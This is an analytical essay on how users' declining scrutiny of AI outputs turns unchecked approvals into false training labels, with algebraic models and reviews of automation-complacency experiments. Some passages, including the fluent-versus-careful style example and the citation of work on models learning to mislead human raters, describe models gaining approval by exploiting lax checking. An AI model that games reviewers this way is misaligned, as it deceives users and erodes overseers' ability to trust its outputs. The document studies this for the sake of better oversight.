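# Declining user checks of AI outputs and the errors they leave in training labels

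## How a user's approval becomes a training label

Companies that run AI assistants record what people do with each output, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code or a chatbot user presses the thumbs-up button. Some companies train later versions of their models on these records. The recorded act then serves as a label, which in machine learning means the grade or correct answer that goes with an example. An approval signal is any act that marks an output as good. People tend to check a system less after it has been right many times, and if they miss an error and approve the output, it is recorded as a success. The resulting label errors are concentrated in the tasks where the model fails.

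A programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that adds up sales between two dates. The assistant has done well all morning. Its new code leaves out the last day of the range, but it runs and the total looks plausible, so the programmer presses Tab to accept it without reading it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a setup for a coding plugin in which pressing Tab sends the entry "accepted=True", while ten seconds without a Tab, or any other edit, sends "accepted=False". Accepted code produces the same entry whether the programmer read every line or none. In this example, the entry is a false approval, a wrong output that the user's signal marks as good. The opposite error, a correct output that the signal marks as bad, is a false rejection.

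### What the user was deciding

Products collect several signals of this sort, and users answer different questions when they give them.

A coding agent, meaning an assistant that carries out multi-step work by itself, often asks the user before it runs a command or opens a file. A user who clicks "yes" is judging the risk of that action, so the click is weak evidence of whether the finished code will be good. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and did not find that those who review code carefully are also more careful when approving actions. Of the developers who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. These are self-reports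 from a volunteer sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Usage records suggest a similar split. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post that argues for replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Part of the gap must come from the prompts, since most probably concern safe, routine commands. Still, a developer who pooled both kinds of click as "approvals" would be treating permission for an action as equivalent to agreement with a plan.

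A programmer who accepts a suggestion in an editor has judged only that starting from it is quicker than typing the code themselves, and may intend to fix it afterwards.

A merged change comes closer to a judgment that the code is correct, because someone has agreed to add it to the shared codebase. Engineers approve a large volume of AI-written code this way. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. How much an approval tells us about correctness depends on the review behind it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents write. Many developers do give these changes extra scrutiny, though. When a change contains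 a lot of AI-written code, 57% look harder at whether it is needlessly large or complex, and only 7% said they review it in roughly the same way as other changes.

Users give a thumbs-up or a heart to show that they like an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction on Meta's chatbot. Users gave it to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. The reaction is therefore weak evidence that a user checked the facts.

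Then there is silence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it, so a missing copy proves little. They model the situation with a simple product:

recorded approval = true preference × whether the user acts

Each term is 0 or 1. Silence is ambiguous in this model, because either factor could be 0. A recorded approval is never ambiguous: it requires a true preference. That is a fair simplification for a study of silence, but the programmer with the sales function breaks it. (One could insist that the programmer did "prefer" the faulty code at that moment. But then preference has stopped tracking correctness, which is no help to anyone training on it.)

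The user's next message can also suggest whether they approved of an output. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mined such messages for feedback and found that training on the messages' content helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Three ways to train on the signal

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate outputs that users approved, so that it becomes more likely to produce the same output for the same request. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, do something close to this for code completion at Tencent Cloud. Their software tracks the spot in the file where the assistant made its suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, they treat whatever code is now in that spot as the answer the model should have given. They call this code "irrefutable ground truth", arguing that programmers are responsible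 for the result and will therefore fix what is wrong.

When programmers fix the model's code, the method has a real advantage because the model trains on the correction instead of its own failed attempt. But if the programmer accepts the sales function without reading it, the faulty function becomes the training target. A second language model trims the code to a suitable length, but it is designed to leave the logic unchanged, so the last day would still be missing. Automated checks also screen the samples and might catch some of these errors. The label still depends on the assumption that the programmer checked the code. The method counts code that the programmer leaves alone as correct, whereas RLinf's plugin counts ten idle seconds as a rejection.

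A developer can instead fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would judge an output. Han and colleagues labeled each chatbot response 1 if it had received a Love reaction and 0 if not, then trained a classifier on a million such examples to estimate the probability of a 1. They trained the chatbot to score highly on this estimate, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They describe the reaction as a practical proxy and do not claim that it captures true satisfaction. A reward model can spread a label error further because it also scores outputs that no user has seen. If users often approve code with a faulty date range, the reward model may give high scores to other code with the same fault.

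Reinforcement learning can also use the signal directly, with no predictive model in between. The developer assigns a number to each outcome and adjusts the model so that actions with higher numbers become more frequent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example for a code editor: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

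0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion exactly when p is above 25%. The reward in the actual product is more complicated, but the example shows that correctness affects the reward only through p. Correctness affects p only to the extent that users check the suggestion, so the faulty sales function still gets the full 0.75.

The same record can serve several of these purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats users' edits as preferences, as examples and as rewards, and finds that no single method is best in every case. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some applications use people's choices between responses only to compare models, not to train them.

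### Kinds of label error

Label noise means labels that differ from the truth. Researchers classify it by what the chance of an error depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines the standard forms, which are easy to restate for approvals.

In random (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped. Accidental clicks come close to this. Class-dependent noise has a separate error rate for each true class. For example, users might approve 40% of wrong outputs and reject 2% of correct ones, with every wrong output equally likely to be approved. In instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies between examples of the same class. Users will rarely approve code with a missing bracket, because it does not run, but they may often approve code that runs and leaves out the last day of a date range.

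Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write ρ(x) for the chance that the label on a particular prompt and response x is wrong. They show that the expected training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, splits for each x into two parts:

(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the true label + ρ(x) × loss against a wrong label

When ρ(x) is small, the true label is the most common one for x. For a good-or-bad label, once ρ(x) passes one half, the best-fitting prediction for x is wrong, even if the data contains accurate labels for other instances. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore assumes that the rates of false approvals and false rejections add up to less than 1 for every instance, not just on average. This means users must approve correct outputs more often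 than comparable wrong ones. Informativeness (J) measures the difference between those two approval rates.

More data may not help either. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) repeated its corruption process ten times for each type of noise. Class-dependent noise spread evenly over the items in a class, while instance-dependent noise repeatedly affected the same items. If most users would overlook the missing day, another hundred approvals only make the wrong label look better supported.

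When users approve outputs without checking them, the resulting label errors fall mainly on outputs the model got wrong, and they agree with the model. This can be called model-correlated label noise. Which standard type of noise it is depends on what counts as the label. If the label is the user's verdict, "good" or "bad", the noise is class-dependent as long as users skip checks regardless of content and catch every error when they do check, because every wrong output then has the same chance of approval. In practice some bugs are easier to see than others, which makes the noise instance-dependent. When a model is trained to imitate approved outputs, the label is the output itself. The wrong label for a request is then the wrong answer the model gave, so the model's weaknesses determine both where the errors fall and what they look like. Users also differ in how much they check, and *Rethinking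 Noisy Label Models* (2021) allows for that by giving each labeler a separate error process.

Labels with the same overall error rate can leave very different shares of bad examples in the training data. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 outputs, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and 50 of the labels are mistaken. If the mistakes are random, about 45 are false rejections and 5 are false approvals. A developer who keeps only the approved outputs then gets 860 examples, of which 0.6% are wrong. If all 50 mistakes are false approvals, the developer gets 950 examples, of which 5.3% are wrong. The labels are 95% accurate in both cases, but the second training set has about nine times the share of bad examples.

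### Why a user misses an error

Automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, typically one that has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that definitions generally share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The research it reviews explains complacency mainly through attention, which people with several tasks shift toward the ones they must perform by hand.

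Checking a system less can be a sensible use of time when it is nearly always right. Partly for that reason, researchers disagree about how to identify complacency. Some infer it only from a missed error, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular, and others compare a person's monitoring with an optimal rate. If a user approves a wrong output without checking it, the training label is false even if the decision not to check was reasonable.

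Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it in clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation. A complacent programmer is busy with something else and never opens the sales function, whereas one with automation bias may give it full attention, wonder whether the range should include its last day, and then accept the assistant's code as the answer without opening the specification. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

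Neither term covers a user who checks properly and still cannot see the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired experienced readers to judge a model's answers about long passages. The readers had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for an incorrect one. They approved between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers even before the model received the training that the study was testing. The model was small and is now well out of date, so these rates are no guide to current systems, but they show that people with a financial reason to check carefully can still miss many errors.

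Two rates distinguish these cases. The checking rate, v, is the probability that a user examines an output before approving or rejecting it. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a user who examines a wrong output notices that it is wrong. Complacency lowers v, and a lack of skill or time lowers d. Automation bias can lower v, if the user skips the check, or d, if the user checks but treats the machine's answer as the evidence. A long run of correct outputs gives users a reason to check less often, but no new reason to be worse at spotting a bug when they do read the code. If d is already low, persuading users to read more will achieve little.

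### The chain of claims

The worry about training on approvals comes down to four claims:

1. As an assistant keeps being right, its users check its outputs less often.
2. Because they check less, they give approval signals to more of its wrong outputs.
3. Those false approvals enter the data on which the developer trains the next model.
4. Training on them reinforces the errors, so that the next model makes mistakes that accurate labels would have removed.

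No known study follows the same users and the same model through all four, and any of them could fail while the others hold. Users might check less overall but still check the outputs that matter carefully, as the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code hints. A reliable assistant also makes fewer mistakes that users could approve, so false approvals do not necessarily rise when users check less.

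Some false approvals may later be reversed. The programmer may find the missing day on Friday and rewrite the function, and a developer who waits to see whether code survives would then record a failure. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes tracking whether an agent's edits persist in the codebase, and argues that errors are less likely to get past people with real work to finish than past a benchmark. That is plausible for bugs with obvious effects, but much less so for a sales total that is slightly too low every month.

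The fourth claim is that training on false approvals makes the model worse. Researchers call this error amplification when the model worsens over rounds of retraining on labels that its own mistakes have corrupted. A model can get worse after training on user signals for many reasons. To show that false approvals are the cause, one has to train the same model on the same examples with accurate labels, and preferably again with an equal number of random label errors, and see whether it performs better.

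## A model of what unchecked approvals do to labels

How much missed checks corrupt the labels depends on how often users check, how well they spot mistakes when they do, and how often the assistant is wrong. If we assume the first claim in the chain, that users come to check less, simple algebra shows how the labels change. It doesn't show whether a model trained on those labels gets worse.

### From checks to labels

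Suppose the programmer examines each output with probability v and approves everything they do not examine. If they examine a wrong output, they notice the error and reject the output with probability d. If they examine a correct output, they still reject it with probability g, perhaps because they mistake an unfamiliar method for a bug.

The programmer rejects a wrong output only if they both check it and notice the fault, which happens with probability vd. They reject a correct one only if they check it and raise a false alarm, which happens with probability vg. So

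P(approve, if wrong) = 1 − vd

P(approve, if correct) = 1 − vg

Informativeness is therefore

J = (1 − vg) − (1 − vd) = v(d − g)

Statisticians call J Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use it in *Rate or Fate?* to analyze reinforcement learning with an unreliable grader. Their theory predicts that the trained model learns if J is positive, more slowly the smaller J is, learns nothing if J = 0, and learns the wrong thing if J is negative. In this section's model, a fall in checking lowers v and moves J toward zero, but cannot make it negative. J is negative only if g is larger than d, meaning that people who check reject correct outputs more readily than wrong ones.

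### An assistant that seems to improve

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, with d = 0.8 and g = 0.05. The catch rate, d, is on the generous side, because the paid readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment let through more than 40% of wrong answers.

If users check 80% of outputs, they reject 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the wrong ones and approve the other 36%. Since a tenth of outputs are wrong, false approvals make up 3.6% of all outputs. Users also reject 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the correct outputs, which is also 3.6% of all outputs. The next case lowers the checking rate and keeps everything else the same.

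| | v = 0.8 | v = 0.4 | v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals, share of all outputs | 3.6% | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| False rejections, share of all outputs | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| Share of label errors that fall on the model's own errors | 50% | 79% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs among the approved | 4.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Outputs that users reject | 10% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Labels that are accurate | 92.8% | 91.4% | 90.4% |
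| J | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.075 |

The assistant is as good in the last column as in the first, but rejections have fallen by seven-eighths. A product team that tracks rejections would probably conclude that the assistant had improved a great deal. At the old checking rate, though, users would reject 4% of even a perfect assistant's outputs because of false alarms, so a rejection rate of 1.25% must mean that users have changed. The team can only spot this if it knows the old checking rate and how often users raised false alarms.

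An audit of label accuracy would not help much either. Accuracy drops by about two and a half points, while the share of label errors that mark a wrong output as "good" almost doubles. With the same d and g, if an assistant is wrong less than about 6% of the time, label accuracy rises as users check less, because the false alarms they avoid outnumber the extra errors they miss. If they stop checking altogether, an assistant that is right 95% of the time gets labels that are 95% accurate, but every label is "good", so the labels cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

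A more reliable assistant could offset the lower v, since false approvals equal the error rate multiplied by (1 − vd). In this example, the error rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.9% to keep false approvals from rising, which is a large but possible improvement.

### When users check everything less

Consider outputs of some kind that are correct with probability q. Users approve them at the rate

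approval rate = (1 − vd) + Jq

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive the same relation for any binary label that noise can flip. If v, d and g are the same for every output, the difference in approval between two kinds of output is J times their difference in quality. A smaller J shrinks the difference in approval, but the better outputs are still approved more often. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of unreliable automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that training methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt also remove the constant part, leaving a signal scaled by J.

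When users check fewer outputs, a developer needs more labels to tell two models apart. Suppose one model is wrong 8% of the time and another 10%. Their approval rates are 91.2% and 90% at v = 0.8, and 98.9% and 98.75% at v = 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional 5% significance test, the developer needs about 9,300 labels per model at v = 0.8 and about 81,000 at v = 0.1, roughly nine times as many. J is eight times smaller at v = 0.1, which by itself would multiply the number by 64, but the increase is smaller mostly because approval rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample. With perfectly accurate labels, the developer would need 3,200 per model.

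A product with millions of users can collect 81,000 labels in a morning, so if checking declined evenly and the developer only compared approval rates, the damage would mostly be the expense of collecting more labels. Treating each label as correct fails much sooner, because once vd falls below one half, users approve even a certainly wrong output more often than they reject it. With d = 0.8, this happens when v drops below 0.625, well before users have stopped checking. A classifier trained to predict the likelier label would then label every output good, although its estimated probabilities could still rank outputs correctly.

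One could try to work backwards to the true error rate:

error rate = (rejection rate ÷ v − g) ÷ (d − g)

For v = 0.1 this correctly gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 10%. But the developer usually observes only the rejections, not v. A developer who believed that users checked 15% of outputs, when they really checked 10%, would estimate the error rate at 4.4%. The formula is very sensitive to v when v is small.

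### When users check some outputs less than others

People check some outputs more closely than others. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a user who accepts, verifies or discards each AI-generated item depending on trust, how much effort the user has left, and what is at stake. It sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for the sort of question people post on a forum for simple explanations. When nothing is at stake, the simulated user accepts everything. Vague citations or a missing calculation may also prompt a reviewer to read more closely.

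Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles. The careful style lists its assumptions and flags the doubtful steps, which gives users something to look into. It is wrong 5% of the time, and users check it half the time. The fluent style reads smoothly and raises no questions. It is wrong 12% of the time, and users check it 5% of the time. With d and g as before, the approval rates are

careful: 1 − 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 95.6%

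fluent: 1 − 0.05 × (0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.05) = 99.3%

The fluent style gets the higher approval rate despite making more than twice as many errors. If users checked both styles half the time, its approval rate would be 93.0%, below the other style's. It comes out ahead once users check fluent answers less than about 31% of the time, so a much smaller gap in checking than the one in the example would produce the same result.

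Training a model on these approvals teaches it to prefer the fluent style. A model that uses the two styles equally is wrong 8.5% of the time and has a 97.5% approval rate. If it always uses the fluent style, its approval rate rises to 99.3%, but it is wrong 12% of the time. More data makes the preference for the fluent style more certain.

This does not show up in J, which is positive for each style (0.375 and 0.0375) and about 0.13 when the styles are pooled. J is positive because users approve correct outputs more often than wrong ones. But they also approve fluent outputs more often than careful ones, and a model can learn that just as well. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a model can learn to trigger errors that depend on some property of the answer, such as its format, but not random ones.

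Uneven checking is not harmful in itself, however. Suppose users check only 10% of outputs overall, but check half of the wrong ones and fewer than 6% of the correct ones. J is then 0.40 and false approvals make up 6.0% of outputs, compared with 0.075 and 9.2% when the same amount of checking is spread evenly. The labels also still rank kinds of output in the right order as long as users check worse kinds at least as often as better ones, because the worse kinds contain more errors and those errors are at least as likely to be caught. Menon and colleagues rely on a related condition to prove that rankings survive some forms of uneven noise. Uneven checking causes trouble with the two styles because users choose what to check by how an answer looks, which is a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

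The same measured fall in the average checking rate could therefore leave labels nearly as good as before or make them rank outputs backwards.

### Why more users do not fix it

Developers often collect several judgments of the same output and use the majority's. Whether this helps depends on v. Suppose nine users judge a wrong output independently. At v = 0.8, each user rejects it with probability 0.64, and a majority rejects it 81% of the time, which is better than a single user. At v = 0.1, each user rejects it with probability 0.08, and a majority rejects it only about 0.03% of the time. The vote is then far worse than a single user because most users approve without looking, and their approvals outnumber the rejections.

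Treating a single rejection as decisive works better. At v = 0.1, at least one of the nine users rejects 53% of wrong outputs, but also 4.4% of correct ones. This relies on the users failing independently, which d = 0.8 does not guarantee. Each user might have an 80% chance of noticing any given error, or all users might notice the same four errors out of five and miss the fifth, however many of them look.

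AI graders share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine leading models used as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. Users may also share their lapses in attention. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can see whether their peers verify AI output. In some settings, seeing others use unverified output erodes checking across the whole group. Making checks easier is not enough to stop this in the simulation, because people are still influenced by their peers. The simulation holds the quality of the AI and the network of contacts fixed, and it offers qualitative predictions rather than forecasts. Still, if something like this happens on real teams, a team's approvals amount to fewer independent judgments than the team has members.

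### How a low checking rate can keep itself low

So far v has been set from outside the model, but in practice it depends on what the user believes about the assistant. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a formal model of how people check and learn from AI judgments, assumes that people who are free to choose whether to check do so more often when the assistant seems less reliable.

Suppose the programmer judges the assistant's reliability by counting every output they didn't reject as a success. At v = 0.8 the assistant appears to be wrong 10% of the time, which happens to be correct. At v = 0.1 it appears to be wrong 1.25% of the time. The programmer remembers the errors they missed as successes, and those errors are labeled as successes in the training data too. If the programmer checks in proportion to how often the assistant seems to fail, then halving v for any reason, such as a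 busy week, also halves the apparent failures, so the lower rate of checking looks justified. Nothing then raises v again, and if it reaches zero, the programmer never sees another reason to check.

A programmer who kept score only on the outputs they had examined would escape this loop, because they would find fault with 12.5% of those outputs (8% real errors and 4.5% false alarms) whether they checked often or rarely. The loop occurs only if people remember an output as right because they didn't notice anything wrong with it. The model assumes they do. That seems a natural mistake when the code runs and the total looks plausible, but errors with obvious effects will correct it, so the loop should be strongest for errors that stay hidden.

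Less checking may also reduce d over time. In *Verification Learning Theory*, each check strengthens the person's grasp of the rule involved, and reading an explanation without checking strengthens it only a small fraction as much. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model organizations that decide how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. In their numerical illustration, an organization with a very informative checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organization has kept up no routine practice. One with a less informative checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. They note that existing evidence from medicine and aviation does not isolate this mechanism.

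Lost skill would barely affect the labels at first. With v at 0.1, a fall in d from 0.8 to 0.5 raises false approvals only from 9.2% to 9.5% of outputs, because users check only 10% of outputs. If a developer then persuades them to check 80% again, false approvals fall to 6.0% rather than the original 3.6%.

### When checking less is the right decision

One objection to all this is that users who check less may simply be spending their time well.

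Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, work out what a fully rational reviewer would do. The reviewer glances at an AI draft and forms an estimate π of the probability that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs K. Each unit of review time costs θ, which includes the delay to everything else in the queue, and removes a share κ of the remaining risk. The first moment of review is therefore worth its cost only if κKπ is greater than θ, or

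π > θ ÷ (κK)

Below that threshold, the best amount of review is none. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a shift toward riskier drafts congests the queue further and raises the threshold from about 11% to about 33%. A reviewer with that queue would approve every draft from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time without checking it, unless something about a particular draft looked off. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that they assume no cognitive bias.

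Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the individual worker. In their model, a worker's benefit from a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so a more accurate AI gives the worker less reason to check. An earlier computer security paper, *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), similarly argued that people who ignore security advice are perfectly rational, because the effort of following it outweighs the direct losses it would prevent.

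This defense does not apply to every decline in checking, though. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The automation's past reliability therefore did not justify looking at that task less in the simulation.

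Even a fully rational user ignores the label's value to later training. Suppose a check takes two minutes, and a missed error wastes fifteen minutes of the user's time. With a 10% error rate and d = 0.8, checking saves the user an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 15 = 1.2 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Now suppose that each false approval, through its effect on the next model, also wastes a total of twenty minutes of future users' time. Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 35 = 2.8 minutes across all users and is worth doing, but the user who does the check still saves only 1.2 minutes.

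Huang and colleagues find the same kind of split between workers and employers. Their example uses illustrative payoffs, a worker of middling speed, and a verification skill of 1 on their scale. In it, the worker no longer benefits from checking once the AI is wrong less than about 6% of the time, while the employer still benefits until the error rate falls below about 0.8%. Even the employer in this model counts only the results of the current task, so neither has a reason to care about the label.

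So the objection and the worry are compatible, and telling users to be more diligent looks like a poor remedy because it asks them to work unpaid for the developer. The objection still has some force when it comes to the size of the harm. In the two-minute example, the missing check is a loss overall only if each false approval does more than ten minutes of harm to future users. One approval among millions might do far less, particularly if the developer has other ways of finding the error. The algebra can't be used to estimate this harm, because the harm depends on what training does with the label.

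### Where the assumptions matter

The model assumes that users approve whatever they do not check. That fits code left in place, but not every signal. Let a be the probability that a user approves an output they have not examined. Then

P(approve, if wrong) = (1 − v)a + v(1 − d)

P(approve, if correct) = (1 − v)a + v(1 − g)

The first term is the same in both lines, so J is still v(d − g), but the errors fall in different places. When a = 0, only users who have checked an output approve it, and 2.3% of approved outputs are wrong however small v becomes. A smaller v only makes approvals scarcer. At v = 0.1, they cover less than 9% of outputs. A developer could train on the approved outputs, as long as they did not count the unapproved ones as bad. A thumbs-up would be ideal if people pressed it only after checking, but the hearts on Meta's chatbot suggest that many people approve outputs without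 checking them.

Using a single value of d is also a simplification, since a missing bracket is easier to see than a missing day. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how the chance of a mistaken preference label varies with features such as the length of the responses, since long ones are more tiring to compare. For each comparison, they use the same flip probability in both directions. Errors in approvals are less symmetric. At v = 0.1 in the main example, users mislabel 92% of wrong outputs and 0.5% of correct ones.

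When d varies between errors, the rate of checking affects which errors get through. Suppose half of the assistant's errors are obvious to anyone who looks (d = 1) and half are subtle (d = 0.6), which keeps the average at 0.8. When users check 80% of outputs, 72% of the false approvals are subtle errors. When they check 10%, the share falls to 51%, close to the errors' natural mix, because most of the obvious errors now get through too. These obvious errors produce bad training labels, but a second reader or an ordinary software test could catch many of them with little effort.

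The model also treats every output as either right or wrong, and every approval as final. A programmer may knowingly accept a flawed draft, intending to fix it later. If the product records the acceptance but not the repair, the label is false, and increasing v or d would not change it.

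## Experiments on how people check automated work

The first claim is that people check an assistant less as it keeps being right. Psychologists have run experiments on this since the early 1990s, first with cockpit and control-room simulators and more recently with AI. Some experiments test for a decline by comparing how many errors people miss early and late in a session. Some compare people who work with more and less reliable machines. Others only count how many planted errors people catch. A low count is worrying, but it isn't evidence of a decline, because people might have caught just as few on the first day.

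Most of these experiments record only whether a person caught an error. They measure vd, the chance that a person checks multiplied by the chance that a check finds the error, so the results can't be used to distinguish people who didn't look from people who looked and saw nothing wrong.

### Watching a machine while doing something else

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant, either low or high. For the rest, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were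 much worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. They caught substantially fewer once the automation took over and they had two other tasks to do.

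This is evidence of a decline over time, but not quite the decline needed to support the first claim. The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the steady automation had low reliability. People may have become less watchful because the machine was predictable rather than because it was accurate. Merritt and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

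The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This fits *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which explains complacency mainly by divided attention. A programmer with nothing to do but review one function may therefore be fairly safe from it, unlike one who has three agents running and a meeting in ten minutes.

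The simulator recorded only the failures people noticed, so it measured vd. Eye-tracking studies help separate v from d. Gouraud and colleagues report that operators look at the raw information less often when automation is on, and Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed failures had looked at the automated display less than people who caught them. Both findings point to a lower v. But complacency persisted when researchers moved the automated task to the center of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, so some people evidently miss failures that are in plain view.

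### Opening the evidence and missing the error

Someone using an AI is given a finished answer to approve, unlike someone monitoring a gauge. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment closer to this situation. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the student decided whether to order the repair it implied. The readings that could confirm or contradict the aid stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, so the software logged exactly which ones each student had looked at. This measures v more directly than most experiments do.

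In the first of two experiments, 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid, and another 14 worked without it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

Over those 18 faults, the students looked at fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones, with no significant decline. Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students working by hand identified the same fault correctly.

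Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing.

Most of the students who got it wrong had checked the evidence but missed the error, so the problem was low d, not low v. A company that logged whether users opened the evidence would have recorded a thorough check from people who then approved the error. The result also weakens the algebra's assumption that d stays fixed as v falls. After a run of correct answers, people may keep opening the evidence but pay less attention to it. The experiment can't establish that attention fell over time, because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

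Students also skipped more checks when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the essential steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to try out the controls. In those harder cases, the students whose aid would carry out the repair by itself skipped the most steps. Both conditions are present when a coding agent makes large changes and applies them itself.

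### Twenty successes or one failure

The second experiment tests the first claim fairly directly. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the same aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of every session. This came after 5 correct diagnoses for half the students and after 20 for the others. Half of each group had also seen the aid fail once at the start.

Five of 44 students missed the final error after 20 correct diagnoses, compared with 6 of 44 after 5 correct diagnoses. The experiment therefore found no sign that a longer run of successes makes people check less, though with so few students it could have failed to detect a real increase in missed errors of up to about 12 percentage points. The students who worked through 20 diagnoses also did not open significantly fewer essential readings as they went on.

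The single early failure had a much larger effect. Of the students who had seen one, 4.5% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. In the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the essential readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students. Their stated trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high even after that.

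Whether the user has ever seen the system fail may therefore matter more than how long it has worked without failing. Every student had been warned that the aid could be wrong, but experiencing an error had a much larger effect than the warning. If the same holds for AI assistants, many users would start out slightly careless and stay that way until they first noticed an error, rather than checking a little less each week.

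This evidence has two limitations. The aid was always right during practice, so some of the decline may have happened before the measurements began. The longest sessions also lasted only about two hours, whereas Manzey and colleagues expect such effects to develop over months and years in real jobs.

The 11 students who accepted the incorrect final diagnosis again split about evenly. Six had not opened all the essential readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

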